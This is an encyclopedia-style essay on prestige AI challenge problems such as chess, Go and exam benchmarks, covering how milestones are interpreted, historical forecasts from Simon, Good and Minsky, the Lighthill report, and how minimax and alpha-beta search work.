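# Prestige challenge problems and judgments of general AI progress, from chess to 2026

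## What prestige challenge problems are and what their results can show

A prestige challenge problem is a single, publicly visible test whose solution many people take as a sign of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) as a whole. Chess was the main example for most of the second half of the twentieth century. Later examples include the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the board game Go, driverless races across the desert, collections of exam questions and famous unsolved problems in mathematics. These tests attracted money, research groups and an audience far outside computer science, and each success started an argument over what it meant. Such tests give investors, governments and the public a simple way to gauge progress if a win at chess, for example, is good evidence that machines will soon do other things. When the evidence is weak, the tests can lead people to expect too much or, after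 a few disappointments, to ignore a real advance.

### Milestones, benchmarks and competitions

A milestone is the passing of such a test, as when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The difference affects what anyone can conclude from a result. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (Volz and Naujoks, 2020) draws this distinction for programs that play games. There, a benchmark contains many test cases, which probe different aspects of an algorithm and ideally cover every type of challenge it will meet in use. A milestone challenge contains one specific problem, in one environment, under stated constraints. Such a challenge can be narrow even when it pushes research to its limits.

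A competition also has a winner, so its organisers have to fix a criterion for winning. Volz and Naujoks point out that any criterion favours some approaches over others and encourages overfitting, in which entrants tune their programs to the measure in ways that help nowhere else. Many machine-learning competitions follow the Common Task Framework. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023), a paper on the online platforms that host such contests, lists its ingredients: public training data, enrolled competitors, and a referee that automatically scores each entry on test data the competitors never see. Hiding the test data guards against contamination, which occurs when a system's training data include test items or close copies of them. A chess match has no hidden data, but a live opponent can steer the game into positions the programmers did not foresee.

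Volz and Naujoks criticize milestones for explaining little. A program that beats a champion usually combines several interacting components and needs expensive hardware and large datasets. Outsiders cannot afford to rerun it with one component removed, and often there is no second successful program to compare it with. An observer therefore learns that the whole system works on this game, but not which component made it succeed or whether that component would help elsewhere.

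Matches against human opponents are also hard to interpret. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) argues that no comparison between human and machine play can be completely fair. For example, the AI company OpenAI built a program for the team video game Dota 2 that received the health and attack strength of every visible unit directly as data, while a human player has to click on the units one by one. The match rules also limited which characters either side could choose. In April 2019 the program beat the world champion team live on stage. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of its competitive games. But one human team beat it ten times in a row, exposing a weakness that the stage match had not shown.

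### Why such tests attract effort

Games are convenient tests because their rules define success and their outcomes can be scored. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) defines a game as a rule-based formal system with a variable and quantifiable outcome, which an agent can affect through its actions. A human champion is also a standard of comparison that newspaper readers understand, even though few of them can judge a search algorithm. Popular games already have an audience, and Canaan and colleagues connect the unusual attention that AI programs for StarCraft and Dota 2 received to both games' existing status as spectator sports.

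Research contests attract entrants with smaller rewards. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023), a companion paper on the life cycle of challenges, lists low entry barriers, small intermediate prizes, an important problem, and the chance of recognition or a job offer as incentives. Once a contest is well established, staying out also puts researchers at a disadvantage. Taking part in CASP, the long-running contest to predict the shapes of proteins, has become nearly a condition of formal recognition among specialists, according to *AI Competitions and Benchmarks, Practical issues* (2024).

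A company that pays for a prestige challenge project can expect publicity if it wins, as IBM could when it paid for Deep Blue and later for Watson, its *Jeopardy!* system. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI evaluation, connects several weaknesses of current tests to commercial interests like these. Private companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, and tests that require a lot of data suit the organisations that own it. Researchers also have more to gain from publishing a new model than from carefully examining an old one.

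Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as quoted in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Applied to AI, it means that a score that tracks general ability can stop doing so once laboratories work to raise it.

Prestige creates pressure to beat a benchmark, so the most famous benchmarks are the most exposed to that pressure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists contamination, tricks that work only on that benchmark, and concentrated effort on it as possible explanations for a high score on a benchmark that laboratories are trying to beat. It also notes that tests meant to last for years can saturate within months of release, meaning that top systems score so high that the test no longer separates them.

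### From one result to a general conclusion

The step from "a machine did X" to "AI in general has advanced" is an inference from evidence, and Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what it depends on. Let T be the hypothesis that the methods behind a success will transfer widely, meaning that they will work on many other tasks, and let S be the success itself. Then:

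P(T given S) = P(S given T) × P(T) ÷ [P(S given T) × P(T) + P(S given not-T) × P(not-T)]

The numbers in this example are invented. Before a contest, an observer puts the probability that a team's methods will transfer widely at 0.2. If they will, the team has a 0.8 chance of success. If they will not, the team still has a 0.4 chance of succeeding through specialised engineering, which is hardware, rules, data or tuning that helps on the test and on little else. Out of 100 such projects, 20 have transferable methods, and 16 of those succeed. Of the other 80, 32 succeed. The probability that a successful team's methods will transfer widely is therefore 16/48, or about 0.33.

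Suppose the rules make specialised engineering nearly useless, so that the chance of success without transferable methods drops to 0.05. The 20 good projects still produce 16 successes, but the other 80 produce only 4, so the probability that a success came from a good project rises to 16/20, or 0.8. Some real contests have rules close to these. In the General Video Game AI Competition, which Canaan and colleagues describe, programs face arcade-style games they have not seen before, so nobody can design a program for a particular game in advance.

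| Invented case | Chance of success if the methods transfer | Chance of success if they do not | Probability of transfer after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised engineering often works | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| The rules block specialised engineering | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| A rich sponsor pays for a very large effort | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| Success is equally likely either way | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

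The headline could be identical in all four cases, so an observer who knows only that a machine won can't tell which row applies. How a team obtained a result therefore matters as much as the result. The third row is counterintuitive. A huge effort makes success more likely overall, but it helps most where the methods would otherwise have fallen short, so we learn less from the success.

The formula's inputs have to be estimated, and two informed people can disagree about the 0.4. The example also treats transfer as a yes-or-no question, although it comes in degrees. Even if T is true, general intelligence may not be close. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that matching humans in one domain is direct evidence of specialised competence under well-defined conditions, and that benchmark performance is probably necessary but never sufficient to support a claim of general intelligence. It is right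 about sufficiency, but evidence that falls well short of proof can still deserve weight, and the move from 0.2 to 0.33 in the example is a real change of opinion.

A formal definition of intelligence leads to similar caution. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed to measure an agent π by its performance across all computable environments. Schaul and colleagues give the measure as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

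where the sum runs over environments μ, V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simple environments thus count for more than complicated ones. Chess is one term in this sum. A program that plays perfect chess and does nothing else raises that term and leaves the others where they were, while a method that transfers raises many terms at once. Nobody can compute the full measure, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. Schaul and colleagues therefore proposed an approximation that draws a large sample of games and gives the agent limited time on each.

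### The first-step fallacy and the AI effect

*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) describes a habit in AI evaluation of treating success on a fixed task as progress towards intelligence, but never as reaching it. This habit combines two opposite errors, both with long histories.

The first-step fallacy is to treat any success on a narrow task as a step along a continuous path to general intelligence. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term after working on machine translation. Early translation programs had quickly solved many problems, which convinced researchers that a working system was near, but those problems turned out to be the easy ones. Bar-Hillel argued that getting a computer to do something a little is a much smaller step than getting it from there to doing it well. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also doubted that such successes lead towards general intelligence at all.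 *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his description of the fallacy as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell finds the same language of first steps in public descriptions of Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

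Some first steps did lead to further progress, however, including ones Dreyfus had dismissed. In 1972 he called enthusiasm for the perceptron, a simple neural network Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated in 1958, a perfect illustration of the fallacy, and he counted Arthur Samuel's checkers program among the field's dead ends. Mitchell describes the perceptron as a rudimentary precursor of today's deep neural networks. Schaul and colleagues credit Samuel's program with arguably the first algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward. TD-Gammon combined the two approaches. It was a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself, and in the early 1990s it came within one point of a former world champion over 40 games. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, from the company DeepMind, learned Go entirely by self-play, and AlphaZero extended a similar design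 to chess and the Japanese game shogi. GPT-3 is also an odd match for Deep Blue on Mitchell's list, because it was already a general-purpose model, one trained system that people could use for many kinds of task, and its successors handle far more of them.

Dreyfus did allow that a sufficiently complex neural network might learn, and he was right to distrust the timetable. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious of its existence, but deep networks did not come to dominate machine learning until about fifty years later. A first step can be in the right direction even if the forecast made from it is badly wrong. Hindsight also makes it easy to pick out the steps that led somewhere. A count of first steps should also include the General Problem Solver, a celebrated program of the late 1950s that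 Allen Newell, one of its creators, abandoned in 1967.

The AI effect is the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Schaul and colleagues list arithmetic, memory, chess and theorem proving as abilities that people treated as signs of human intelligence until machines surpassed them. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) adds translation and flawless conversation. Someone with this habit can watch machines succeed many times without ever revising their opinion of AI. The same person can also make the opposite error of reading too much into a machine's performance. Canaan and colleagues cite a *Weekly Standard* writer who dismissed Deep Blue's play in one game as mere calculation and saw brilliance and creativity in the next.

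Yet some tests did turn out not to need intelligence, or at least not the kind people had in mind. Researchers used to argue that serious progress in chess would yield techniques for real-world problems, to which Schaul and colleagues reply "well, no". Mitchell makes a related point about language benchmarks, which researchers name after the skills they hope to test, such as reading comprehension. Headlines then announce that computers read better than people, but many of these tests allowed machines to score well through statistical shortcuts, without the skill in the name. Such tests lack construct validity, meaning that they do not measure the ability they are said to measure. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* accordingly gives a kinder explanation of moving goalposts, that people revise their tests because they have come to understand intelligence better.

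Which reading is correct depends on the reason a critic gives. A critic who finds that the program exploited a shortcut has learned something about how it succeeded and should think less of the success, but the mere fact that a machine did it is no reason to. Brute-force search is an intermediate case. It seems unlike thought, but *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* observes that evolution also produced the human brain by something like brute force, so a method's dull mechanism does not settle how much it can achieve.

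In the Bayesian example, the first-step fallacy amounts to always assuming the second row of the table, as if specialised engineering never produced a success, and the AI effect to assuming the last row, where no success can change the observer's mind.

### Four questions, and what "misled" would mean

The same four questions apply to each case, from chess to the mathematics of 2026. How much money, staff, time and computing did the effort take? How much of the engineering was specific to the test? What carried over to other tasks? And what did people conclude about AI in general?

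The answers to the first two questions help to place a milestone in the right row of the table. Transfer shows up only later, and it has to be looked for in both the system and its methods, because a system can be useless outside its test while its methods spread. Samuel's program, for example, only ever played checkers. Adoption can also be slow for mundane reasons. Volz and Naujoks note that Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves by sampling many possible continuations of a game, did well in research competitions for a decade but had much less effect on commercial games. They suggest that studios on tight budgets could not justify the cost of learning it.

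It matters who drew a conclusion from a challenge result. Deep Blue's builders avoided speculating about the future of AI in their paper, while some journalists wrote about conscious computers. Canaan and colleagues, who collected these reactions, warn that their examples are not a statistically representative sample. The same caution applies to any list of famous failed predictions, since people tend to remember a prediction because it failed.

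*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that many highly visible benchmarks do nothing except exclude outsiders from the discussion and mislead the public into thinking that AI systems are becoming more human-like. Flaws in a test cannot establish that the public is misled, because people may know about the flaws and discount the score.

Showing that milestones systematically misled forecasters or governments would require forecasts recorded before and after a milestone, an outcome to compare them with, and errors that lean in one direction. The earlier forecasts are needed to tell whether the milestone changed anyone's mind, and the outcome is needed to tell whether that change was a mistake. Errors that scatter evenly in both directions suggest that the forecasting was difficult rather than biased.

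Another invented example shows how much evidence this takes. Before each of ten milestones, a panel gives a 30% chance that some related practical use of AI will arrive within ten years, and after each milestone it raises the figure to 60%. If six of the ten uses arrive on time, the panel was right to raise its forecasts. If three arrive, it would have done better to leave them at 30%. If nine arrive, it raised them too little, which is also an error, in the sceptical direction. Even a result of three could be due to chance. If the ten outcomes are independent and the 60% forecasts are sound, three or fewer uses will arrive on time in about one such series out of eighteen.

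## Chess as the test of machine thought, 1950 to 1973

### Why researchers chose chess

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950), he conceded that the problem was perhaps of no practical importance, but he thought it an ideal one to start with. The moves and goal of chess are sharply defined, the game is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, and its separate squares and pieces suit a digital machine. People also generally believe that skilful chess requires thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their definition of thinking.

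Later writers called this narrowing of the concept of thinking the AI effect, and Shannon described it before any computer had played a game. But his dilemma concerns only what people would call the machine. It does not address whether the methods behind a chess program would work on anything else. Separately, Shannon hoped that a solution would act as a "wedge" for attacking more significant problems, and he listed eight kinds of machine that might follow, including machines for translating languages, routing telephone calls, orchestrating a melody and making strategic decisions in simplified military operations. He believed that all eight were possible in the immediate future.

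Shannon also showed why a computer could not calculate the whole game. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side produces roughly 1,000 possibilities. A game of 40 moves by each side has about 1,000^40, or 10^120, variations. A machine that checked one variation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Shannon proposed instead that the program look a few moves ahead, score the resulting positions with a rough formula, and assume that each player would pick the best move available (a procedure called minimax search). In a February 1950 article for the general public in Scientific American, he wrote that the chief weakness of such a machine was that it would not learn from its mistakes.

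Checkers, Nim and Go have exact rules too. Nathan Ensmenger (2011) argues in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that researchers favoured chess because of the culture around it. Europeans and Americans had long regarded chess as one of the highest achievements of intellect, while few people outside Asia played Go. In *An Example of Human Chess Play*, Allen Newell and the economist Herbert Simon (1964), two founders of AI research, also attributed the preference for chess to its Western reputation as "a pure contest of intellect". Many early computer scientists played chess, and computer companies recruited programmers who did.

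Chess players had also built much of what an experimenter needs. They had recorded centuries of games in a standard notation, which made the games usable as data, and books of openings and endgame puzzles supplied test cases. Players who competed by post were used to opponents they could not see. By the 1960s the US Chess Federation had adopted the Elo system, which rates players numerically based on their results, so a programmer could measure improvement from one year to the next. Ensmenger points out that researchers in language processing or deductive reasoning had no comparable measure.

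When the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify the expensive computer time he was spending on correspondence chess in 1965, he called chess "the drosophila of artificial intelligence", after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is simple, cheap and quick to study. The comparison became popular in the field, but Kronrod eventually lost the directorship of his institute after physicists complained that he was wasting its computers.

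The strongest statement of what success at chess would mean appears in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*, a 1958 paper by Newell, Simon and the programmer Clifford Shaw. They called chess the intellectual game par excellence and wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Ensmenger attributes this sentence to a 1973 article by Simon and William Chase, but it comes from the 1958 paper. No program could play chess well in 1958, so the sentence was an untested prediction about what a future success would show.

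According to Ensmenger, the 1958 paper presented computer chess as valuable because it was a deliberate attempt to simulate human thought, so a program had to find good moves for the right reasons. A machine that won by searching faster would not have met this condition, which later quotations from the paper tend to omit.

### The four predictions of 1957

In a 1957 talk, Simon listed four things that he and Newell expected to happen within ten years. The talk was printed the next year under both their names. The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints the list and the evidence they gave for it.

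| Prediction, due by 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beat the champion in a match in 1997, thirty years late, though the title was not at stake |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra, in 1996; AI systems settled far more famous problems in 2026 |
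| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date, because the prediction does not say which critics, or how many |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about such programs | Unfulfilled: computer models became an ordinary tool, but psychologists still state most theories in other forms |

The blog's version of the fourth prediction leaves out the original's words "about the characteristics of computer programs" after "qualitative statements". Without them, almost any theory in psychology would fit the prediction, and it could hardly fail.

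The theorem prediction is the one whose fulfilment is hardest to date. The 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture fulfils it if the conjecture was important enough and if proving a conjecture posed by a human counts as discovery. If the result must be one that mathematicians everywhere recognise as major, the prediction was not fulfilled until 2026, 59 years after the deadline.

Simon warned his audience that these were very strong assertions and that there were still very few examples of successful programs. His best example was a program he had written with Newell and Shaw that proved theorems in logic. He also mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter O from A, a computer that designed small electric motors, another that composed music, and a "pretty fair" checkers player. He could say only that several machines played rudimentary chess.

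*A Checkered Past* (2019), a master's thesis on early game-playing programs, describes a chess program written by scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Their computer had so little memory that they shrank the board to six squares by six and removed the bishops, and the program still took about twelve minutes per move. It played only three games, one against itself, one against a master, and one against a beginner with a week's experience. A forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years was extrapolated from this work.

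Simon never withdrew the predictions. In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed him to ask for the source of the one about chess. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called all four a highly successful exercise in futurology and said that he would make them again for the same reasons. His defense is reasonable if the question is what computers would eventually do, but he had predicted the chess result within ten years, by 1967, and it took forty.

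### Good, Minsky and the quotations that went astray

Other forecasts of the period predicted machines as intelligent as people, rather than success at single tasks. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and placed the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973.

The British mathematician I. J. Good revised his forecast several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. This assumed it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He thought such a machine could then design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year and put the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $50 million to $5 billion. By 1970 he expected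 a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 date.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave less precise dates. In 1961 he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

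Minsky probably never made the forecast he is most famous for. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser found further reasons to distrust the article. Its author, Brad Darrach, described a robot named Shakey hurrying from office to office, but Bert Raphael, who worked on the project, said that nobody had demonstrated the robot for Darrach. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later remembered expecting an intelligent machine in four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing that range dates from 1981, so his recollection is weak evidence of what he thought in 1970.

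Muehlhauser also defends Simon's much-quoted 1960 statement that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with people face to face. This defence shows that Simon was not forecasting mass unemployment, but it does not make his claim about what machines would be able to do any less bold. Comparative advantage determines who does which job most economically, and people can have it even when machines can do every job.

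More cautious forecasts existed but are quoted less often. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported in 1960 that a study group for the US Air Force did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He said people and computers might need to work as partners for ten years or for five hundred. A 1972 survey of computer scientists also found a wide range of opinion. The *Life* article should not count as evidence, but the signed forecasts of Simon, Good and Minsky are enough to show that several leading researchers expected progress to come much faster than it did.

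### How much of the optimism came from chess

Edward Feigenbaum, who had studied under Simon, and the writer Pamela McCorduck blamed chess directly in a passage from their 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes. They recalled that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and thought they could isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other work. Feigenbaum and McCorduck added that somebody should have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional.

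This is a firsthand account, and the 1958 sentence about the core of human intellect supports it. But Feigenbaum and McCorduck were looking back after the hopes had failed, and Muehlhauser says only that faith in chess may have partly encouraged the optimism.

Judging by the reasons they gave, the forecasters' optimism also had causes other than chess. Simon's evidence in 1957 was mostly about theorem proving. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which, he noted, cannot play draughts at all. He expected the steps from there to a human baby, and then to a Newton, to be comparatively easy. Minsky put game-playing machines first in his 1967 list of beginnings, but he went on to programs that handled algebra and ordinary language. Muehlhauser also cites a history of the field according to which early researchers assumed they would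 find out how people think within a matter of years. That belief would have given them grounds for optimism whatever happened in chess.

Researchers also had no chess milestone to extrapolate from, since no program had beaten a human in an official tournament before 1967. The test set out earlier therefore cannot be applied, because it compares forecasts made before and after a milestone. If chess misled researchers in these years, it was because of a theory about what a future success would prove.

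Researchers expected computers to succeed at chess soon. At a party in Edinburgh in 1968, John McCarthy, who had organised the 1956 workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, bet the Scottish chess champion David Levy that a computer would beat him within ten years. *A Checkered Past* records that by 1971 four scientists had joined in, for a total of £1,250. Levy won the bet in 1978.

Some of the methods did spread to other problems, as Shannon had hoped. *A Checkered Past* credits work on games with early advances in programming languages and machine learning. In 1961 Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, built a device out of matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. Beads inside the boxes determined its moves. After each game, Michie added beads for moves that had led to a win, making those moves more likely, and removed beads for moves that had led to a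 defeat. Reinforcement learning uses the same principle. But chess programmers of the period relied on search and hand-written scoring formulas, so simpler games contributed most to machine learning.

### Dreyfus and MacHack

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose first-step fallacy the previous section described, published an attack on AI research called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. In it he mocked the chess programs of the day, one of which had recently lost to a ten-year-old. AI researchers responded by arranging for him to play MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt and others at MIT that in 1967 became the first to beat a human in official tournament play. Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers ran a headline to the effect that a ten-year-old could beat the machine, but the machine could beat Dreyfus. Ensmenger writes that researchers went on using the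 affair to deflect criticism of the field.

The game did show that computer chess had improved. Dreyfus had used a weak program to make the field look foolish, and MacHack, which appeared within two years, was much better. It was also good evidence against the claim that no computer would ever play respectable chess, if readers had taken him to mean that.

Dreyfus's main argument was that success on simple, well-defined tasks did not show that researchers were approaching general intelligence, and he had never claimed to be a strong player. A competent chess program would beat a poor player whether or not that argument was right. His loss was therefore nearly as likely in either case, and by Bayes' rule it should hardly change anyone's opinion. A win for Dreyfus would have proved just as little, since the next program might still have succeeded. To answer him, the researchers would have had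 to show that what they had learned from MacHack worked on a different kind of problem.

### The Lighthill report

A few years later the chairman of Britain's Science Research Council, Brian Flowers, wanted an outside opinion on AI. The council paid for most academic research in the field, and the grant applications were getting larger. The Edinburgh group was also quarrelling internally and pressing for an expensive American computer. Flowers asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician known for his work on fluids, who spent two months reading and corresponding with researchers. One of them, the computer scientist Christopher Strachey, told him that AI "has suffered more from the incautious comments of its friends" than from any direct attack. Lighthill dated his survey July 1972, and the council published it with replies in early 1973 as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill,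 Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He found some respectable results in two of them, advanced automation and the use of computers to study the brain. The third, which he called building robots, covered any program that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, including chess programs. It was supposed to connect the other two and make AI a single subject, and he judged it a failure. The cause he stressed most was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in possibilities that Shannon had calculated for chess and that Lighthill also found in theorem proving and speech recognition.

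Some of Lighthill's correspondents expected an all-purpose machine intelligence in the 1980s, while others thought nothing of the kind would come in the twentieth century. In the few paragraphs on chess in his part of the report, *Part I Artificial Intelligence*, he advised anyone who had to choose between these views to look at the state of chess programs. He argued that chess was so complicated that a computer's speed need not decide the game, and that the programmers had not lacked resources, because computer manufacturers wanted a spectacular victory to help sell their machines.

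He found the results discouraging. After 25 years, the best programs played at the level of an experienced amateur in an English county club, and masters beat them easily. He thought it more important that people deserved most of the credit for even this modest success. Human experts had used their own knowledge of chess to build the formula the programs used to score positions, and the computer contributed "its speed, reliability and biddability". He noted that nobody at the time considered learning programs applicable to computer chess. He concluded that programs built on detailed human knowledge of one narrow problem had some promise, while the general-purpose program was "as remote as ever".

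Lighthill was right to ask how much of the engineering was specific to chess, since a scoring formula full of chess knowledge is of little use for anything else. But he also counted weak play against the field while crediting good play to the programmers. By that reasoning, a far stronger program of the same design would have earned AI no more credit.

Newell, Shaw and Simon had been hopeful because they assumed that progress in chess tracks progress towards general intelligence, so that success at chess would bring general intelligence close. Lighthill relied on the same assumption when he inferred from the lack of success that general intelligence was far away. Deep Blue later beat the world champion without having general intelligence. Mediocre chess in 1972 was therefore weak evidence about how far off general intelligence was, because it could equally have meant that computers were still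 too slow. *A Checkered Past* agrees with Lighthill that chess programs had stagnated and were not significantly stronger in 1973 than in 1963. That seems too harsh, given that they had gone from losing to a child to playing at county-club level.

Lighthill was equally unwilling to generalise from a success. The most admired AI program of 1972 was Terry Winograd's, which could hold a typed conversation in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. It had revived hopes across the field, further evidence that chess was not the only source of optimism. Lighthill praised Winograd's thesis at length but remarked that one swallow does not make a summer. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent the method from working on a much wider range of subjects.

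Lighthill's own forecasts had mixed results. He was right that no general-purpose intelligence would appear by 2000, but wrong about some narrower tasks. For example, he described the recognition of handwritten characters as completely out of reach, but by the late 1990s neural networks were reading handwritten cheques for banks. In a critical review of the survey, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, John McCarthy noted that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and listed many authors but no specific papers, though the survey does list Winograd's thesis.

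Historians have since questioned how independent the verdict was. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) reports the historian Jon Agar's finding that the research council had given Lighthill quite strong guidance about what it expected him to find. Agar's paper *What is science for?* (2020) also links the verdict to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Someone who believed this was likely to judge chess programs harshly however well they played.

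Ensmenger dates the report to the late 1970s and writes that it reduced funding for AI research worldwide. The date is several years too late, and the effect was mainly British. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government ended its support for AI research in all but two universities. An overview written decades later for an online copy of the report describes a loss of confidence among British academics that lasted almost a decade. American funding fell for different reasons. The US government had stopped paying for machine translation after a critical review in 1966, and the Mansfield Amendment later required the Pentagon's research agency to favour projects with a military purpose. The field did not shrink everywhere. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson, in a history Muehlhauser also cites, calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" for AI, because the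 promise of practical applications kept overall funding up. Chess programmers had an advantage in the 1970s because they could prove with tournament results that their programs kept winning more games.

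## Chess machines from tournament programs to Deep Blue, 1970 to 1997

In 1970 the computer scientist Monty Newborn turned a proposed public demonstration of chess computers into a competition, and eight programs entered. It became an annual event sponsored by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), and a world championship for programs began in 1974. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, credits the ACM events with providing twenty years of experimental data and a public testing ground for new algorithms. The tournaments also determined which methods survived, and by the end of the 1970s most of the strong programs used the same basic method to choose moves.

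### How a chess program chooses a move

A chess program compares positions with an evaluation function, a formula that turns each position into a number. A simple one counts the pieces: one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. It then adds smaller amounts for advantages such as control of important squares. Positive totals favour White and negative totals favour Black.

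On its own, the formula doesn't account for upcoming moves. If White's queen has just captured a protected pawn, the formula scores White as a pawn ahead, although Black is about to take the queen. The program therefore looks ahead and applies the formula to later positions. Suppose White can choose between moves A, B and C, and Black has three possible replies to each. The scores below are invented.

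| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| B | 0 | +6 | +5 | 0 |
| C | +2 | +4 | +7 | +2 |

Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so each move is worth only the lowest score in its row. White should choose C, which guarantees +2. Move B could lead to +6, but only if Black blunders. This is the minimax search that Shannon had proposed. In a deeper tree the program works backwards from the last positions, taking the lowest score wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

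Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move while scoring fewer positions. Suppose the program goes through the table row by row. The replies to A show that White can get at least +1. The first reply to B leads to 0, so Black can hold White to 0 or less after B. B is therefore worse than A whatever the other two replies lead to, and the program skips them. It still has to check every reply to C, because none of them brings the score down to +1. In total, it scores seven positions instead of nine. The method is named after two numbers the program keeps: alpha, the score White can already guarantee, and beta, the score to which Black can already hold White.

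The order of the moves matters a great deal. If the program had started with C, and had looked at Black's best reply first each time, it would have needed only five positions: three for C and one each for A and B. For a tree with W moves in every position and a depth of D half-moves (a half-move is a move by one side), Marsland gives the smallest possible number of end positions as

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

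where the brackets mean rounding D/2 up in the first term and down in the second. With W = 3 and D = 2, this is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

A chess player has about 38 legal moves on average, according to Ensmenger. Two moves by each side, or four half-moves, lead to 38^4 = 2,085,136 end positions. With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta pruning needs to score only 38² + 38² − 1 = 2,887 of them, about one in 700. A program could then look eight half-moves ahead by scoring about 4.2 million positions, twice as many as a four-half-move search without pruning.

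No program can reach the best case, because it would need the best moves in advance, but programmers found quick ways to guess them. Many programs try captures first. In iterative deepening, a program searches one half-move ahead, then two, then three, and starts each search with the move that looked best in the previous one. A transposition table stores the scores of positions already examined, since different orders of moves often lead to the same position.

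### Searching everything or searching selectively

In his 1950 article, Shannon distinguished two kinds of program. Type A examines every legal move to a fixed depth. Type B uses rules of thumb to pick a few promising moves and examines those further. Shannon preferred Type B because it was closer to how strong players think, and he expected Type A programs to be slow and weak. A Type B program may discard the best move, whereas a Type A program can use alpha-beta, which skips only moves that cannot affect the result.

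Most early programmers chose Type B because their computers were too slow for anything else. In the 1960s, a Type A program from Moscow beat a Type B program from MIT in a nine-month match played by telegraph. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) describes the match as the first contest between the two types. Type B programs, which searched selectively, continued to overlook good moves. According to Ensmenger, programmers almost completely abandoned Type B after Chess 4.0, which used full search with alpha-beta, won the ACM championship in the early 1970s.

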